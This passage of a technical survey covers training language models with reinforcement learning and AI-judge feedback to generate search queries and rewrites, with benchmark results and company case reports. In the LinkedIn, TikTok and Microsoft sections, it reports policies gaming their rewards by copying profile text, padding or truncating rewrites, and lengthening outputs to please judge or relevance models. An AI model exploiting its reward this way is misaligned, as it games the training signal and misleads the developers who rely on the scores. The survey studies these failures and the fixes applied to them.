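On MS MARCO, reinforcement learning seems to improve retrieval, while prompting seems to make it worse. On the thoroughly labelled sets, prompting the same small model beats reinforcement learning by 6.0 and 3.5 points. A likely explanation is that the generated passages lead to good documents that nobody labelled in MS MARCO, so they count as errors. This explanation needs a direct test, because the queries also differ and the smaller sets have only about 50 each. If it is right, a reward computed from sparse labels also mistrains the policy, because it penalizes expansions that retrieve relevant but unlabelled documents. A judge model that reads the retrieved documents could avoid this, which may be the best argument for AI feedback in query expansion.

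### Searches that need reasoning

Most of these benchmarks test retrieval of a fact or a passage on a stated subject. HotpotQA is harder because many of its questions require information from two documents, and model size mattered more than training on this benchmark. With Contriever, the original query scored 63.8. The prompted 7-billion-parameter model lowered this to 60.1, OPQE raised it to 64.9, and GPT-4o-mini reached 68.2. To write a useful passage for such a question, a model must infer the connection between the documents or have learned it already, and a reward for good rankings can't easily supply missing knowledge.

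Xu and colleagues tested only single searches. An AI agent can instead search, read the results and write a new query, so it doesn't have to guess the missing connection in advance. It is not yet known whether a trained expansion model still helps such an agent.

Another option is to leave the query alone and improve the retriever. *ElicitR*, a 2026 ICML paper, argues that retrievers built from language models can already reason about relevance, but the usual contrastive training suppresses this ability. Its method trains a small language model alongside the retriever on queries with relevant and irrelevant documents, so that the retriever learns finer distinctions than whether a document is relevant or not. If this works well on difficult searches, it would reduce both the need for generated expansions and the delay they cause.

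## Benchmark tests of generated training queries

When generated queries are used to train a retriever, feedback training affects search results less directly than it does in query expansion. It changes the queries, which then change the retriever, so a better score for the queries matters little unless the retriever also ranks documents better.

### From a query to a trained retriever

Each generated query and its source document form a positive pair. Training compares the source document with other documents, called negatives, using the contrastive loss given earlier for dense retrieval. The loss is $-\log p^+$, where $p^+$ is the source document's value of $e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(q,d)/\tau}$ divided by the sum of these values over all the documents compared, including the source. The derivative of the loss with respect to a negative's similarity to the query is $p^-/\tau$, where $p^-$ is the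 same fraction for that negative. So the more similar a negative is to the query, the more strongly training reduces that similarity.

Suppose the source is an article about heart attacks and the only negative is an article about panic attacks. The similarities in this table are invented, and $\tau$ is 0.05.

| Query | Similarity to source | Similarity to negative | Negative's share | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
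| What are the symptoms? | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.69 |
| What are the symptoms of a heart attack? | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.7% | 0.007 |
| Why chew an aspirin while waiting for the ambulance? | 0.50 | 0.55 | 73% | 1.31 |

The article about panic attacks also answers "What are the symptoms?", which makes it a *false negative*. Training on that vague query pushes the article away about 75 times as hard as training on the query that mentions heart attacks. The heart attack query is correct, but the retriever can learn almost nothing more from it. The aspirin query is the most useful, because only the source answers it and the retriever hasn't learned that yet.

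Many systems use the other documents in the same training batch as negatives. In a large collection, most of these are unrelated to the query, but in a small one, several may answer it. *Promptagator* (Dai, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) therefore cut the batch size from about 6,000 to 128 for collections with fewer than 50,000 documents. Other systems use *hard negatives*, which are documents that an existing retriever ranks high for the query. The retriever learns more from these, but when the query is vague, many of them answer it.

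### Generating many queries and discarding most

The older remedy was to generate far more queries than necessary and discard the bad ones. *InPars* (2022) prompted GPT-3 with three example pairs from MS MARCO to generate queries for 100,000 documents, then kept the 10,000 queries with the highest average log-probability per token. This filter resembles the self-scoring in the theory of Huang and colleagues and probably favours generic queries in the same way.

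Jeronymo, Fadaee and colleagues (2023), in *InPars-v2*, used a reranker to choose the 10,000 queries instead. They then trained a separate reranker on the selected pairs for each of 18 BEIR datasets. Without synthetic data, the reranker averaged an nDCG@10 of 0.533. The original InPars data raised this to 0.539, and the new data raised it to 0.545. They had also replaced GPT-3 with the open model GPT-J, so the filter may not account for all of the 0.006 gain over the original InPars data. Generating the 100,000 queries took about 30 hours on one GPU, and the filter discarded 90% of them.

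Promptagator's filter comes closer to measuring distinctiveness. Given up to eight examples from the target task, a language model with 137 billion parameters wrote eight queries per document. Dai and colleagues trained a first retriever on all of these queries, then used it to search the collection with each query. They kept only the queries that ranked their own source document first, and continued training the retriever on those. The filter raised nDCG@10 by 2.5 points on average and helped on 8 of 11 datasets. Most of the discarded queries either were general enough to match many documents or contained invented details. The filter also removed some good queries that the first retriever couldn't handle, like the aspirin query above, and it hurt results on the smallest datasets.

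### Training the generator on rankings

Filtering out bad queries doesn't change the generator, so it keeps producing them at the same rate. *Aligning Web Query Generation with Ranking Objectives via Direct Preference Optimization* (Coelho et al., 2025) instead uses the ranking signal to train the generator.

They began with a Llama 3 model that had already learned to write queries from GPT-4's examples. Its prompt contains two documents, and it has to write a query that fits one better than the other. The baseline therefore already had some information about distinctiveness. For each of 100,000 web pages, the generator wrote five queries, and the researchers tried two ways of ranking them:

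- A small reranker scored each query with its page. The software then drew two of the five queries at random and preferred the one with the higher score.
- GPT-3.5 saw the page and all five queries and picked the best and the worst.

The generator was then trained with DPO on one set of pairs or the other, which took about ten hours on eight GPUs. The GPT-3.5 version is RLAIF in the strict sense. It may also produce cleaner pairs, because its two queries always come from opposite ends of the ranking, while two randomly chosen queries may have almost equal scores.

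The trained generators wrote one query for each of about a million new pages, and a retriever with 0.5 billion parameters was trained on these queries. The most relevant outside comparison is MiniCPM-Embedding, a larger retriever whose training queries came from the same generator before DPO.

| Retriever | Parameters | Training pairs | MS MARCO documents (reciprocal rank) | MS MARCO passages (nDCG@10) | DL19 (nDCG@10) | DL20 (nDCG@10) |
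|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | – | – | 0.230 | 0.228 | 0.506 | 0.480 |
| MiniCPM-Embedding, queries before DPO | 2.4 billion | 2 million | 0.318 | 0.298 | 0.573 | 0.565 |
| DPO with the reranker | 0.5 billion | 1 million | 0.373 | 0.329 | 0.617 | 0.534 |
| DPO with GPT-3.5 | 0.5 billion | 1 million | 0.380 | 0.334 | 0.621 | 0.550 |

GPT-3.5's choices worked at least as well as the reranker's scores on all four tests. This is one of the best results for a language model's feedback in search. But the comparison with MiniCPM-Embedding doesn't isolate the effect of DPO, because besides using different queries, Coelho and colleagues prepared their retriever on 100,000 MS MARCO documents before training it.

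A separate experiment, with the reranker version only, comes closer to isolating the effect of DPO. The generator wrote 250,000 queries before DPO and another 250,000 after, and each set was used to train the same kind of retriever. Three measurements improved. The reranker's scores for the queries rose clearly, but this mainly confirms that DPO worked, since it had trained the generator to raise those scores. The share of queries whose own page appeared in the top 100 results, from a search of 35 million pages, rose from 62% to 92%. This is better evidence, because a different model ran the search. The strongest evidence is the trained retriever's mean reciprocal rank on MS MARCO documents, which rose from 0.164 to 0.263, because this measurement depends on human labels.

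Some of that gain probably comes from having more training pairs. Coelho and colleagues discarded queries that failed the top-100 check, which left 156,000 pairs before DPO and 231,000 after it. With the aligned generator, increasing the queries from 250,000 to a million raised the score from 0.263 to 0.373, or about 0.055 per doubling. If unaligned queries scale similarly, 48% more pairs would account for about 0.03 of the 0.10 gain. The baseline was also weak, scoring 0.164, well below BM25's 0.230.

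DPO also changed the style of the queries. For one page, the generator before DPO wrote a complete question about how to adjust the idle of a 2003 Toyota Tacoma with a 2.4-liter engine. Afterwards it wrote "Adjusting idle on 2003 Toyota Tacoma". The new query is less specific because it omits the engine size, but it looks more like what people type into a search engine. MS MARCO consists of real web queries, so part of the gain may come from this resemblance and might not carry over to other kinds of search. *Learning to Select* (2026) used synthetic queries for a different purpose, to help a model choose which dimensions of a vector to use. They helped on MS MARCO but brought only marginal gains on the scientific and medical collections SciFact and NFCorpus.

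The experiment also lacks a best-of-five baseline, in which the original generator would write five queries per page and the reranker would keep the best. That might match DPO in quality, but it would take far more computation at scale. Ten million pages would require 50 million queries and as many reranker scores. DPO needed 500,000 of each for its one-time training, after which the generator writes one query per page.

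### Tests on equal budgets

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful comparison of plain and trained query generators in *Lean Finder V2*. They built a search engine for Mathlib, a library of more than 400,000 theorems and definitions in the formal language Lean. They had trained its retriever on long, detailed descriptions, but people and coding agents typically write queries of about 15 tokens.

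Qwen3-4B was trained with GRPO to write short queries for given theorems. The reward is the product of two scores. The first comes from a judge model, GPT-OSS-120B, which gives 1 if the query fits the theorem and 0 if it doesn't. The second measures how difficult the query is for the current retriever. It is 0 if the theorem ranks in the top 5, rises to 1 by rank 30, and returns to 0 beyond rank 100. The retriever is then trained on the new queries, and a second round repeats the process against the improved retriever.

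This table shows nDCG@10 on 810 short queries written by people. The retrievers had matched training budgets.

| Queries added to the retriever's training data | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.611 |
| From the untrained generator | 0.628 |
| From a generator fine-tuned on real queries | 0.632 |
| After GRPO with the judge's verdict only | 0.623 |
| After GRPO with the difficulty reward only | 0.602 |
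| After GRPO with both | 0.682 |
| Both, with a second query per theorem from the same generator | 0.676 |
| Both, with a second query per theorem after another round of GRPO | 0.732 |

A generator trained on the judge's verdict alone, which is ordinary RLAIF with a pointwise score, did no better than the untrained generator. Dong and colleagues similarly found a gain of only 0.003 from RLAIF training data. One likely reason is that a capable generator already writes queries that fit. If all eight queries in a group pass, their advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from them.

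The judge was still necessary because the difficulty reward alone made the retriever worse than adding no queries. The easiest way to write a difficult query is to write one that doesn't match the theorem. Adding the judge raised the score from 0.602 to 0.682. AI feedback set a condition that every query had to meet, while the retriever provided the signal for improvement.

Coelho and colleagues rewarded queries that a reranker scored as relevant, while Lu and colleagues rewarded queries that were hard for the retriever. Both can work because a contrastive loss trains a retriever poorly when the pairs are mismatched or too easy. In the web experiment, 38% of the original queries failed to retrieve their own page in the top 100, so mismatched pairs were the main problem. The Mathlib retriever was already strong, so it had little left to learn from easy queries. Hard queries carry a greater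 risk of false negatives, which Lu and colleagues reduced by excluding from the loss any negative that scored well above the source document.

Training the generator helped mostly on short queries. On 2,526 detailed queries, the retriever scored 0.743 when trained without generated queries, 0.729 with queries from the untrained generator, and 0.749 with queries from the generator after both rounds of GRPO.

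A less favourable result comes from Krastev, Hamar and colleagues (2025), in *InPars+*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. For each of 100,000 MS MARCO passages they had three queries, one each from the small model, a 70-billion-parameter model and a person. A score that combined vector similarity with BM25 selected the best and the worst. They then trained rerankers on 10,000 generated queries per dataset, with these results in nDCG@10:

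| Source of the training queries | TREC-COVID | NFCorpus | ArguAna | SciFact | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (BM25 only) | 0.595 | 0.322 | 0.397 | 0.679 | 0.498 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, InPars prompt | 0.845 | 0.380 | 0.126 | 0.759 | 0.528 |
| The same after preference training | 0.778 | 0.372 | 0.253 | 0.746 | 0.537 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning prompt | 0.856 | 0.390 | 0.368 | 0.786 | 0.600 |
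| The same after preference training | 0.867 | 0.371 | 0.417 | 0.761 | 0.604 |

(The averages follow from the four scores. The paper gives 0.531 and 0.490 for the InPars prompt before and after training, which don't match them.)

With the same prompt, preference training added less than 0.01 on average, and with the InPars prompt it lowered three of the four scores. A better prompt added about 0.07 without any training. Part of the problem was the score used to select the pairs, which gave a human-written query 36.1 out of 100 and a "query" in which the trained model had copied the document 99.6. Such a copy is almost useless for training a reranker. Krastev and colleagues had excluded very high scores from the training data to prevent this, but the model still copied documents occasionally. Deleting the copies afterwards is simpler, and *InPars Toolkit* (2023) includes an option for this.

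### A retriever and a generator that train each other

*Reinforced Information Retrieval* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, Reinforced-IR, that also alternates between training a generator and a retriever. A prompted language model writes the training queries and discards those it classifies as irrelevant. Preference training does not affect these queries, only the hypothetical documents that the generator later adds to a user's query.

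Each round has two steps. In the first, the generator writes several imagined documents for every synthetic query, and the software measures how close each one brings the query's vector to the source document. The best and worst form a DPO pair if the best beats the plain query and leads the worst by a set margin. In the second step, the generator ranks a list of documents by relevance to the query, and the retriever learns to reproduce that order. This is also AI feedback, but it trains the retriever instead of the text generator.

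The table gives nDCG@10 times 100, averaged over eight BEIR datasets and five specialized collections from AIR-Bench. All methods used the same synthetic queries. BGE-M3 had already been trained on many labelled datasets, unlike Contriever.

| | Contriever, BEIR | Contriever, AIR-Bench | BGE-M3, BEIR | BGE-M3, AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original retriever | 35.4 | 28.6 | 46.7 | 41.8 |
| Trained on synthetic queries | 44.0 | 38.4 | 50.9 | 42.9 |
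| The same with prompted query expansion | 46.1 | 31.7 | 51.1 | 38.5 |
| Reinforced-IR | 52.3 | 41.2 | 55.6 | 45.0 |

Most of Reinforced-IR's advantage seems to come from training the retriever. On BEIR with Contriever, the three retriever steps added 4.2, 4.1 and 2.1 points. After the first generator step, the score was 40.5, no better than the 40.6 from ordinary prompted expansion. The later generator steps added 1.1 and 0.3. When Li and colleagues replaced DPO with fine-tuning on the best imagined documents, the final score fell by 1.7 points on BEIR and 0.6 on AIR-Bench. Training the retriever with ordinary contrastive training instead of the generator's document rankings lowered the scores more, by 3.0 and 2.3 points. The language model's judgement therefore helped more in ranking documents than the preference signal did in improving the generated text.

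The table also shows that synthetic queries help a strong retriever less. On AIR-Bench, training on them added 9.8 points to Contriever but only 1.1 to BGE-M3. When the whole gain is 1.1 points, the effect of improving the queries is hard to measure.

### Better generators and more data

Current query generators need less filtering than those of 2022. In *Study on LLMs for Promptagator-Style Dense Retriever Training*, Gwon, Jedidi and Lin (2025) repeated the Promptagator method with ten open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters and no filter. On seven datasets, the original Promptagator averaged 44.7 without its filter and 46.0 with it. Nine of the ten open models scored between 43.7 and 46.2, so the best of them matched Promptagator with its filter. Model size made no clear difference above 3 billion parameters.

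Filtering generated queries can do harm when the generator is already good. Krastev and colleagues trained a small reranker on queries from Llama 3.1 8B. Filtering these queries with a larger reranker raised the score on SciFact from 0.707 to 0.719 but lowered it on TREC-COVID from 0.775 to 0.733. If the queries a reranker scores highest are worse training data than a random selection, training the generator to write more of them is unlikely to help.

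More data may narrow the gap between trained and untrained generators, but the evidence is mixed. With 250,000 queries, DPO improved the web retriever by 0.10. MiniCPM-Embedding, with two million pairs from the untrained generator, came within 0.055 of the aligned version, though the larger model may explain some of the smaller gap. In the Mathlib tests, adding a second query per theorem from the untrained generator lowered the score slightly, from 0.628 to 0.620, so it was no substitute for queries aimed at the retriever's current mistakes.

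### Good queries that are too alike

Scoring queries one at a time doesn't reveal whether a training set contains the same question many times. Gwon and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B rate generated queries for relevance from 0 to 3 and compared the ratings with the performance of retrievers trained on those queries. They found no correlation overall. With the standard sampling settings, the correlation was negative (−0.48 over 21 results), so sets with higher ratings tended to produce worse retrievers. One explanation they suggest is that the best-rated sets contained more near-duplicates. With settings that produced more varied queries, the correlation was positive (0.37) but not statistically significant.

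*Complexity-Aware Training for OOD Generalization in Dense Retrieval* (Feng, Nishida and colleagues, 2026) tested how the diversity of training queries affects retrieval. GPT-4o-mini wrote five queries for each of 8,000 documents, either as paraphrases of one question or as different kinds of query, such as keywords, comparisons and "why" questions. Both sets had the same number of queries and were used to train the same retriever, Contriever. The table shows nDCG@10 times 100 on four sets of questions that often require several documents to answer.

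| Test set | Paraphrases | Varied queries |
|---|---|---|
| NovelHopQA | 52.3 | 62.1 |
| HotpotQA | 52.6 | 56.6 |
| MuSiQue | 35.2 | 35.7 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 66.3 | 63.2 |

Varied training queries helped most on NovelHopQA, whose questions contain the most content words, and hurt performance on 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions contain the fewest. Feng and colleagues conclude that complex queries need varied training data, though four datasets are weak evidence for a general rule. On web queries similar to the training data, resemblance to human queries mattered more than variety. With one training query per document, InPars-style queries scored 56.3 on these web queries, while queries from the prompt designed for variety scored 52.9.

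Preference training could easily make the generated queries less varied, because it concentrates probability on the kinds of query that score well. Coelho and colleagues tested their retrievers only on web queries, where a loss of variety should do the least harm. They suggest using several generators to make the queries more diverse, but didn't measure how DPO had changed query diversity.

### When the reranker and the retriever make the same mistakes

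InPars-v2 filtered its generated queries with monoT5-3B trained on MS MARCO, then used them to train a model that started from the same training. The filter therefore kept the pairs that this model already scored as most relevant. Such pairs add little to what the model has already learned, which may be one reason the average rose by only 0.012 over the model without synthetic data.

Shared mistakes are most visible on ArguAna, where the query is an argument and the right document is a counter-argument. A reranker trained to match questions with answers has learned the wrong kind of relevance for this task. It scored 0.379, below BM25's 0.397, and training on the queries it had selected lowered the score to 0.369. Jeronymo and colleagues found in early tests that a prompt written for ArguAna added more than 10 points. Promptagator, which used task-specific examples and a filter trained only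 on the resulting queries, reached 0.594 with its retriever alone. DPO with an unsuitable reranker would probably do more harm than filtering with it, because the generator would learn to avoid the queries the task requires.

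## Case reports from commercial search

Public benchmarks show how a trained model ranks documents for a fixed set of queries, and a company with its own search engine can also test the model on its users. Since 2024, several companies have reported on models they trained to write text for search. Most used clicks or a relevance model as feedback, but LinkedIn used a language model's judgement and described what went wrong in unusual detail.

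### Job queries from member profiles

Job seekers usually type only a few keywords, which may leave out much of what they are qualified to do. In *Designing Reward Signals for Portable Query Generation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to suggest a job search query based on a LinkedIn member's profile. They wanted the query to be *portable*, meaning it gives the role and perhaps the seniority and field, but nothing that identifies the member. For a profile with the headline "Senior data engineer at Acme, Leeds, 2019–2024", a portable query would be "senior data engineer". Portability is almost the opposite of distinctiveness, because the query has to find jobs that suit the member rather than retrieve the member's profile.

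The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, already fine-tuned for this task. The judge, Qwen3-8B, received the profile and one query and marked each of five rubric criteria, including portability and conciseness, as pass, partial or fail. Fixed rules converted the marks to a score $N$ from 1 to 5. The reward was $(N-3)/2$, which ranges from −1 to 1.

Liu and colleagues trained on about 80,000 profiles and tested on about 50,000 from other countries. They had a second judge, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, score 1,000 of the test profiles, and treated differences of up to 0.03 in its average score as ties.

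| Training | Independent judge | Change from SFT | Training judge | Change from SFT | Average query length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 0.595 | | 0.282 | | 14.1 |
| GRPO, early rubric | −0.646 | −1.241 | −0.815 | −1.097 | 105.9 |
| GRPO | 0.559 | −0.036 | 0.374 | +0.092 | 17.1 |
| PPO | 0.612 | +0.017 | 0.389 | +0.107 | 18.3 |
| RLOO | 0.688 | +0.093 | 0.525 | +0.243 | 17.2 |
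| REINFORCE++ | 0.702 | +0.107 | 0.524 | +0.242 | 16.7 |
| GRPO with a rule against copying | 0.706 | +0.111 | 0.548 | +0.265 | 17.2 |

RLOO and REINFORCE++ are similar to GRPO and also work without a value model. RLOO compares each text's reward with the average reward of the other texts in its group, and REINFORCE++ compares it with the average of the whole training batch.

The best result was a gain of 0.111, or about 0.22 points on the original five-point scale. PPO tied with the SFT model, although training with PPO took about 30% longer than with the other algorithms.

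### Copied profiles and padded queries

The early rubric had no penalty for copying, and the policy learned to paste long passages of the profile into its queries. When Liu and colleagues rescored these queries with the later rubric, 82.7% fell into the lowest tier. The judge probably rated copied text highly because text taken from a profile always fits the member.

The later rubric penalized copying, but the 8-billion-parameter judge still sometimes gave copied text a high score. Liu and colleagues added a simple program that runs before the judge. If a query contains six consecutive words or a date range from the profile, the program sets the reward to −1 and skips the judge. With this rule, GRPO went from 0.036 below the SFT model to 0.111 above it.

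TikTok had a similar problem with a reward that came from a relevance model. *CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained to rewrite a search query using the last video the person had watched. The reward was high when TikTok's relevance model scored the videos people had clicked above those they had skipped. The policy learned to add phrases covering several possible meanings of the query, because the relevance model slightly favoured overlapping words. More and more rewrites were also cut off at the 30-token limit, which the reward didn't penalize because the relevance model scored only the text before the cut.

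The reward kept rising, and the team noticed the problem only because it was also tracking the length of the rewrites. It added mild penalties for long and cut-off rewrites. In a controlled comparison, the penalties lowered the average length from 27.6 to 22.9 tokens and the share of cut-off rewrites from 82% to 38%, while the reward rose slightly. The team then retrained the model every week for five months and released a new version only if it passed automatic checks. Four of the 20 versions failed. Three of those failed only on checks of the text itself, such as its length, so checking the reward alone would have missed them.

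### Why GRPO did worse without the rule

RLOO and REINFORCE++ did well at LinkedIn without the rule, and Liu and colleagues found no copying in either method's outputs. They suspect that GRPO did worse because it divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the policy writes four queries for a profile. The judge gives three good ones a 4 (a reward of 0.5) and mistakenly gives a copied one a 5 (a reward of 1). The copied query's reward is 0.375 above the group's mean of 0.625. GRPO divides that difference by the standard deviation, about 0.217, which gives the copied query an advantage of 1.73.

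| Rewards in the group | GRPO advantage of the top query | RLOO advantage of the top query |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.73 | 0.5 |
| 1, −1, −1, −1 | 1.73 | 2 |

GRPO reinforces the copied query as strongly as it would a perfect query among three useless ones. With RLOO, the update is four times weaker in the first case than in the second. (Some software uses the sample standard deviation, which gives 1.5 instead of 1.73, again for both groups.)

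*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that subtracting the group's mean is equivalent to RLOO's method up to a constant factor. In a group of four, the factor is 3/4, so 0.5 in the table becomes 0.375 in the calculation. The main difference between the two advantages is therefore the division.

Other experiments also suggest that this division can do harm. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), removing it improved the quality and variety of a model's answers when the rewards came from a noisy reward model. Removing it made little difference in mathematics, where the rewards were exact. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a recommendation task in which the reward is the share of people who named an item. An item named by one person out of 40 can get the same advantage as an item named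 by all 40. Training with this reward failed on one model but worked on another once the researchers controlled output length, so the problem doesn't always arise.

However, the LinkedIn figures don't fit the copying explanation well. A policy that exploits its judge should get high scores from it, but GRPO without the rule reached only 0.374 with the training judge, far below the 0.525 that RLOO reached with the same reward. Its queries also averaged only 17 characters, or two to three words, so few of them can have contained six copied words. The policy seems more likely to have learned little from noisy scores than to have learned to copy. The division could also cause this, and the rule may have helped by removing some of the wrong scores during training.

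Liu and colleagues could have tested the explanation directly by running GRPO without the division, but they report no such run. They also report no repeated runs, so chance may account for part of the 0.147 difference that they attribute to the rule.

### Gains that shrink under another judge

The training judge overstated the improvement. For GRPO with the rule, it measured a gain of 0.265, 2.4 times the 0.111 measured by the independent judge. The ratio was similar for RLOO and REINFORCE++, and about six for PPO. For GRPO without the rule, the training judge measured a gain of 0.092 and the independent judge a loss of 0.036. A company that relied on the training judge might have released a model worse than its existing one.

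The two judges used different rubrics, so the factor of 2.4 doesn't come only from the policy adapting to its judge. The independent judge's rubric had a sixth criterion, which the policy had never trained on. It penalized queries that were too general and replies saying the role was missing when the profile clearly gave one. Liu and colleagues write that the Llama judge behaved similarly with the training rubric, but they give no figures.

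The independent judge also scored the SFT model much higher than the training judge did, which left less room for improvement. Training closed 37% of the gap between the SFT model's score and the maximum of 1 according to the training judge, and 27% according to the independent one. By this measure, the training judge overstated the gain by a factor of about 1.4.

Liu and colleagues report no human ratings or live test to confirm the gain. They also report no results from running the queries through LinkedIn's job search, although they define portability by the jobs a query returns. LinkedIn does run live tests of other search components. *Unified Semantic Modeling Framework for Large-Scale Job Understanding at LinkedIn* (2026) reports significant gains in user activity from fine-tuned models that extract information from job postings.

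An older study at Microsoft used only one kind of judge, so it is harder to tell how much its results overstate the gain. *Token-level Proximal Policy Optimization for Query Generation* (Ouyang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained to predict a person's next searches from earlier searches, clicks and other activity. The method, token-level PPO (TPPO), rewards each token separately, so that training can target the word that was wrong. LLaMA 3 70B marked every word as relevant (2) or irrelevant (1) to the person's history, and a reward model learned to predict these marks. If the policy suggests "makeup remover, walmart" to someone who has only searched for cosmetics, "walmart" gets the lower reward.

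Even an irrelevant word earned a positive reward, so the policy could increase its reward by writing more. Ouyang and colleagues therefore multiplied the rewards by a factor that falls toward zero beyond a suggested length. When they made this penalty too weak, the outputs became too long.

On public search logs from AOL, LLaMA-70B rated 41.3% of the SFT model's outputs as relevant, compared with 47.7% after PPO and 50.0% after TPPO. On Microsoft's private data, PPO added 1 to 7 points to the SFT model's score, depending on the test period and the scoring prompt, and TPPO added another 2 to 4. The training labels came from the same family of models as these ratings, so these gains may be inflated too. Both datasets included the searches people made next, but Ouyang and colleagues don't report how often the model predicted them. They write that Microsoft deployed the model successfully, but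 give no online results.

Supervised fine-tuning probably mattered more than either form of reinforcement learning. On a smaller dataset, Mistral-7B without fine-tuning produced relevant queries 46% of the time, compared with 84–87% for the model with supervised fine-tuning on the main private test sets.

### Product search at Walmart and eBay

Online shops have many human relevance labels, which they can use to train a relevance model that then supplies the feedback. This isn't strictly RLAIF, but the reports are useful evidence of what preference training can add in a real search system.

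In *Query Generation with Direct Preference Optimization for Document Expansion in E-commerce Search*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model at Walmart to write queries that are added to product listings. They first fine-tuned T5-base, a small model (220 million parameters), on queries that had led shoppers to products. For a water dispenser for pigeons and parrots, the fine-tuned model wrote some useful queries but also "pig waterer". A relevance model then labelled the generated queries as exact, substitute or irrelevant. Each DPO pair contained an exact query and an irrelevant one for the same product.

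People rated five queries for each of 1,000 products. The changes in this table are relative to the SFT model. The filter discards queries that the relevance model scores below a threshold.

| | Exact queries | Irrelevant queries | New words per product |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | | | 6.0 |
| SFT and filter | +1.5% | −15.2% | 5.8 |
| SFT and DPO | +8.1% | −49.9% | 5.0 |
| SFT, DPO and filter | +9.6% | −64.5% | 4.9 |

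DPO halved the number of irrelevant queries, while the filter alone removed less than a sixth of them. This is some of the best evidence from a company, because people rated the queries and the baseline was the same model before DPO. However, DPO also lost one in six of the new words that document expansion is supposed to provide. A second round of DPO brought no further improvement.

On a larger test set rated by the relevance model, two passes of DPO reduced irrelevant queries by 19.9%. Replacing T5-base with Mistral 7B, which is about 30 times as large, reduced them by 22.8% without DPO. DPO was therefore nearly as effective as switching to a much larger model, but the comparison favours DPO because the same relevance model was used for training and testing.

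Another Walmart project measured how much of the gain comes simply from having generated text. Walmart's ranking model normally reads only product titles, because reading full descriptions would take too long. In *Generating Query-Relevant Document Summaries via Reinforcement Learning*, Yadav, Kang and colleagues (2025) had Mistral-7B summarize the descriptions. The reward was highest when the ranking model gave the title and summary the same relevance score as the title and full description.

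On 4,781 queries with human labels, adding summaries from the untrained model raised nDCG@5 by 0.39% over titles alone. The gain was 0.68% with DPO training and 0.80% with GRPO training, so roughly half of the GRPO gain came from adding a summary and half from the training. For rare queries, the gain was 0.59% before training and 1.03% after GRPO.

eBay's results look much more dramatic. Zhang, Mandal and colleagues (2025), in *LESER*, trained Llama 3.2 3B to expand vague queries such as "sleep improvement". The model reads the first search results and suggests several more specific searches. The reward combines the relevance of the products found, as scored by a model trained on human labels, with their number. Zhang and colleagues used a form of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

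The test used 10,000 real queries. Expansions from the prompted model improved the average relevance of the results for 8.9% of queries, compared with 32.4% after fine-tuning and GRPO. A prompted GPT-4.1 reached 27.8%, which is close to the trained model's result given the variation between runs. These percentages count only the queries that improved and leave out how many got worse. The relevance scores come from a model like the one used for the reward.

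### What the live tests compare

In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns some users to the new system and others to the old one. This is a much better check than a judge model's score, because it measures what people do. But if the whole system is new, the test can't separate the effect of preference training from the effects of the other changes.

| System | Compared with | Result with live users |
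|---|---|---|
| Walmart, added queries | Older query generator | 0.36% more search sessions with an item added to the cart |
| Walmart, summaries | Titles only | 0.26% more orders per visitor |
| eBay, expanded queries | Search without them | More clicks and sales, sizes confidential |
| TikTok, rewritten queries | Search without them | Fewer changed queries, sizes not given |
| Apple, query completions | Older system | 5.44% fewer characters typed, 3.46% more suggestions taken |
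| WeWrite, rewritten queries | Existing video search | 2.97% fewer reformulated queries |

The last row comes from *When & How to Write for Personalized Demand-aware Query Rewriting* (2026), which describes WeWrite, a video-search system trained with SFT and reinforcement learning. WeWrite also increased the number of videos watched for more than ten seconds by 1.07%.

None of these tests compared the same model before and after preference training. Walmart's test of added queries introduced DPO and the filter together. Its test of summaries compared GRPO summaries with no summaries. If the gain in orders splits the same way as the gain in nDCG@5, training accounts for only about 0.13% more orders. Neither Walmart test found a statistically significant increase in the value of sales.

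Apple's report is the most useful on this point because people rated the model at each stage of training. In *Unifying Ranking and Generation in Query Auto-Completion via Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to suggest queries as a person types in an app search. They fine-tuned it mainly on examples from a larger model and then applied DPO. The reward combined six scores for qualities such as relevance, safety and likely clicks. Only one score clearly came from language-model judges, which checked whether the information retrieved for the prompt supported each suggestion.

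| | Human relevance rating (0 to 1) | Preference over the old system (2 = strong) |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 0.653 | |
| SFT | 0.689 | +0.50 |
| SFT and DPO, without the score for clicks | 0.698 | +0.69 |
| SFT and DPO, all six scores | 0.699 | +0.40 |

SFT accounted for nearly four-fifths of the improvement in the relevance rating. When raters compared each model with the old system, they favored the final model less than the SFT model. Apple tested the final model on live users. Adding the score for clicks may have made the model better at attracting clicks but less appealing to raters.

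DPO was more useful for removing rare failures. With the larger of Apple's two models, 3.96% of suggestion lists had at least one query that found nothing suitable before DPO, and 0.49% did afterwards. The feedback for this came from running the queries through Apple's search engine. The share of lists with a suggestion that the language-model judges rated as unsupported barely changed, from 9.72% to 9.43%. This isn't a fair comparison of the two kinds of feedback, because the six scores had different weights, which Yuan and colleagues don't give.

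### Private data and selective publication

Company reports are good evidence that a method can run at scale, within strict time limits and on a changing catalogue. They also show practical failures that a short academic experiment might miss, such as the slow growth of TikTok's rewrites.

The size of the benefit is harder to judge because Walmart gives most of its results as relative changes and keeps the starting values private. For example, halving the number of irrelevant generated queries would remove ten out of every 100 queries if 20 were irrelevant before DPO, but only two if four were. Outsiders also can't repeat the tests because they don't have the search logs or relevance models.

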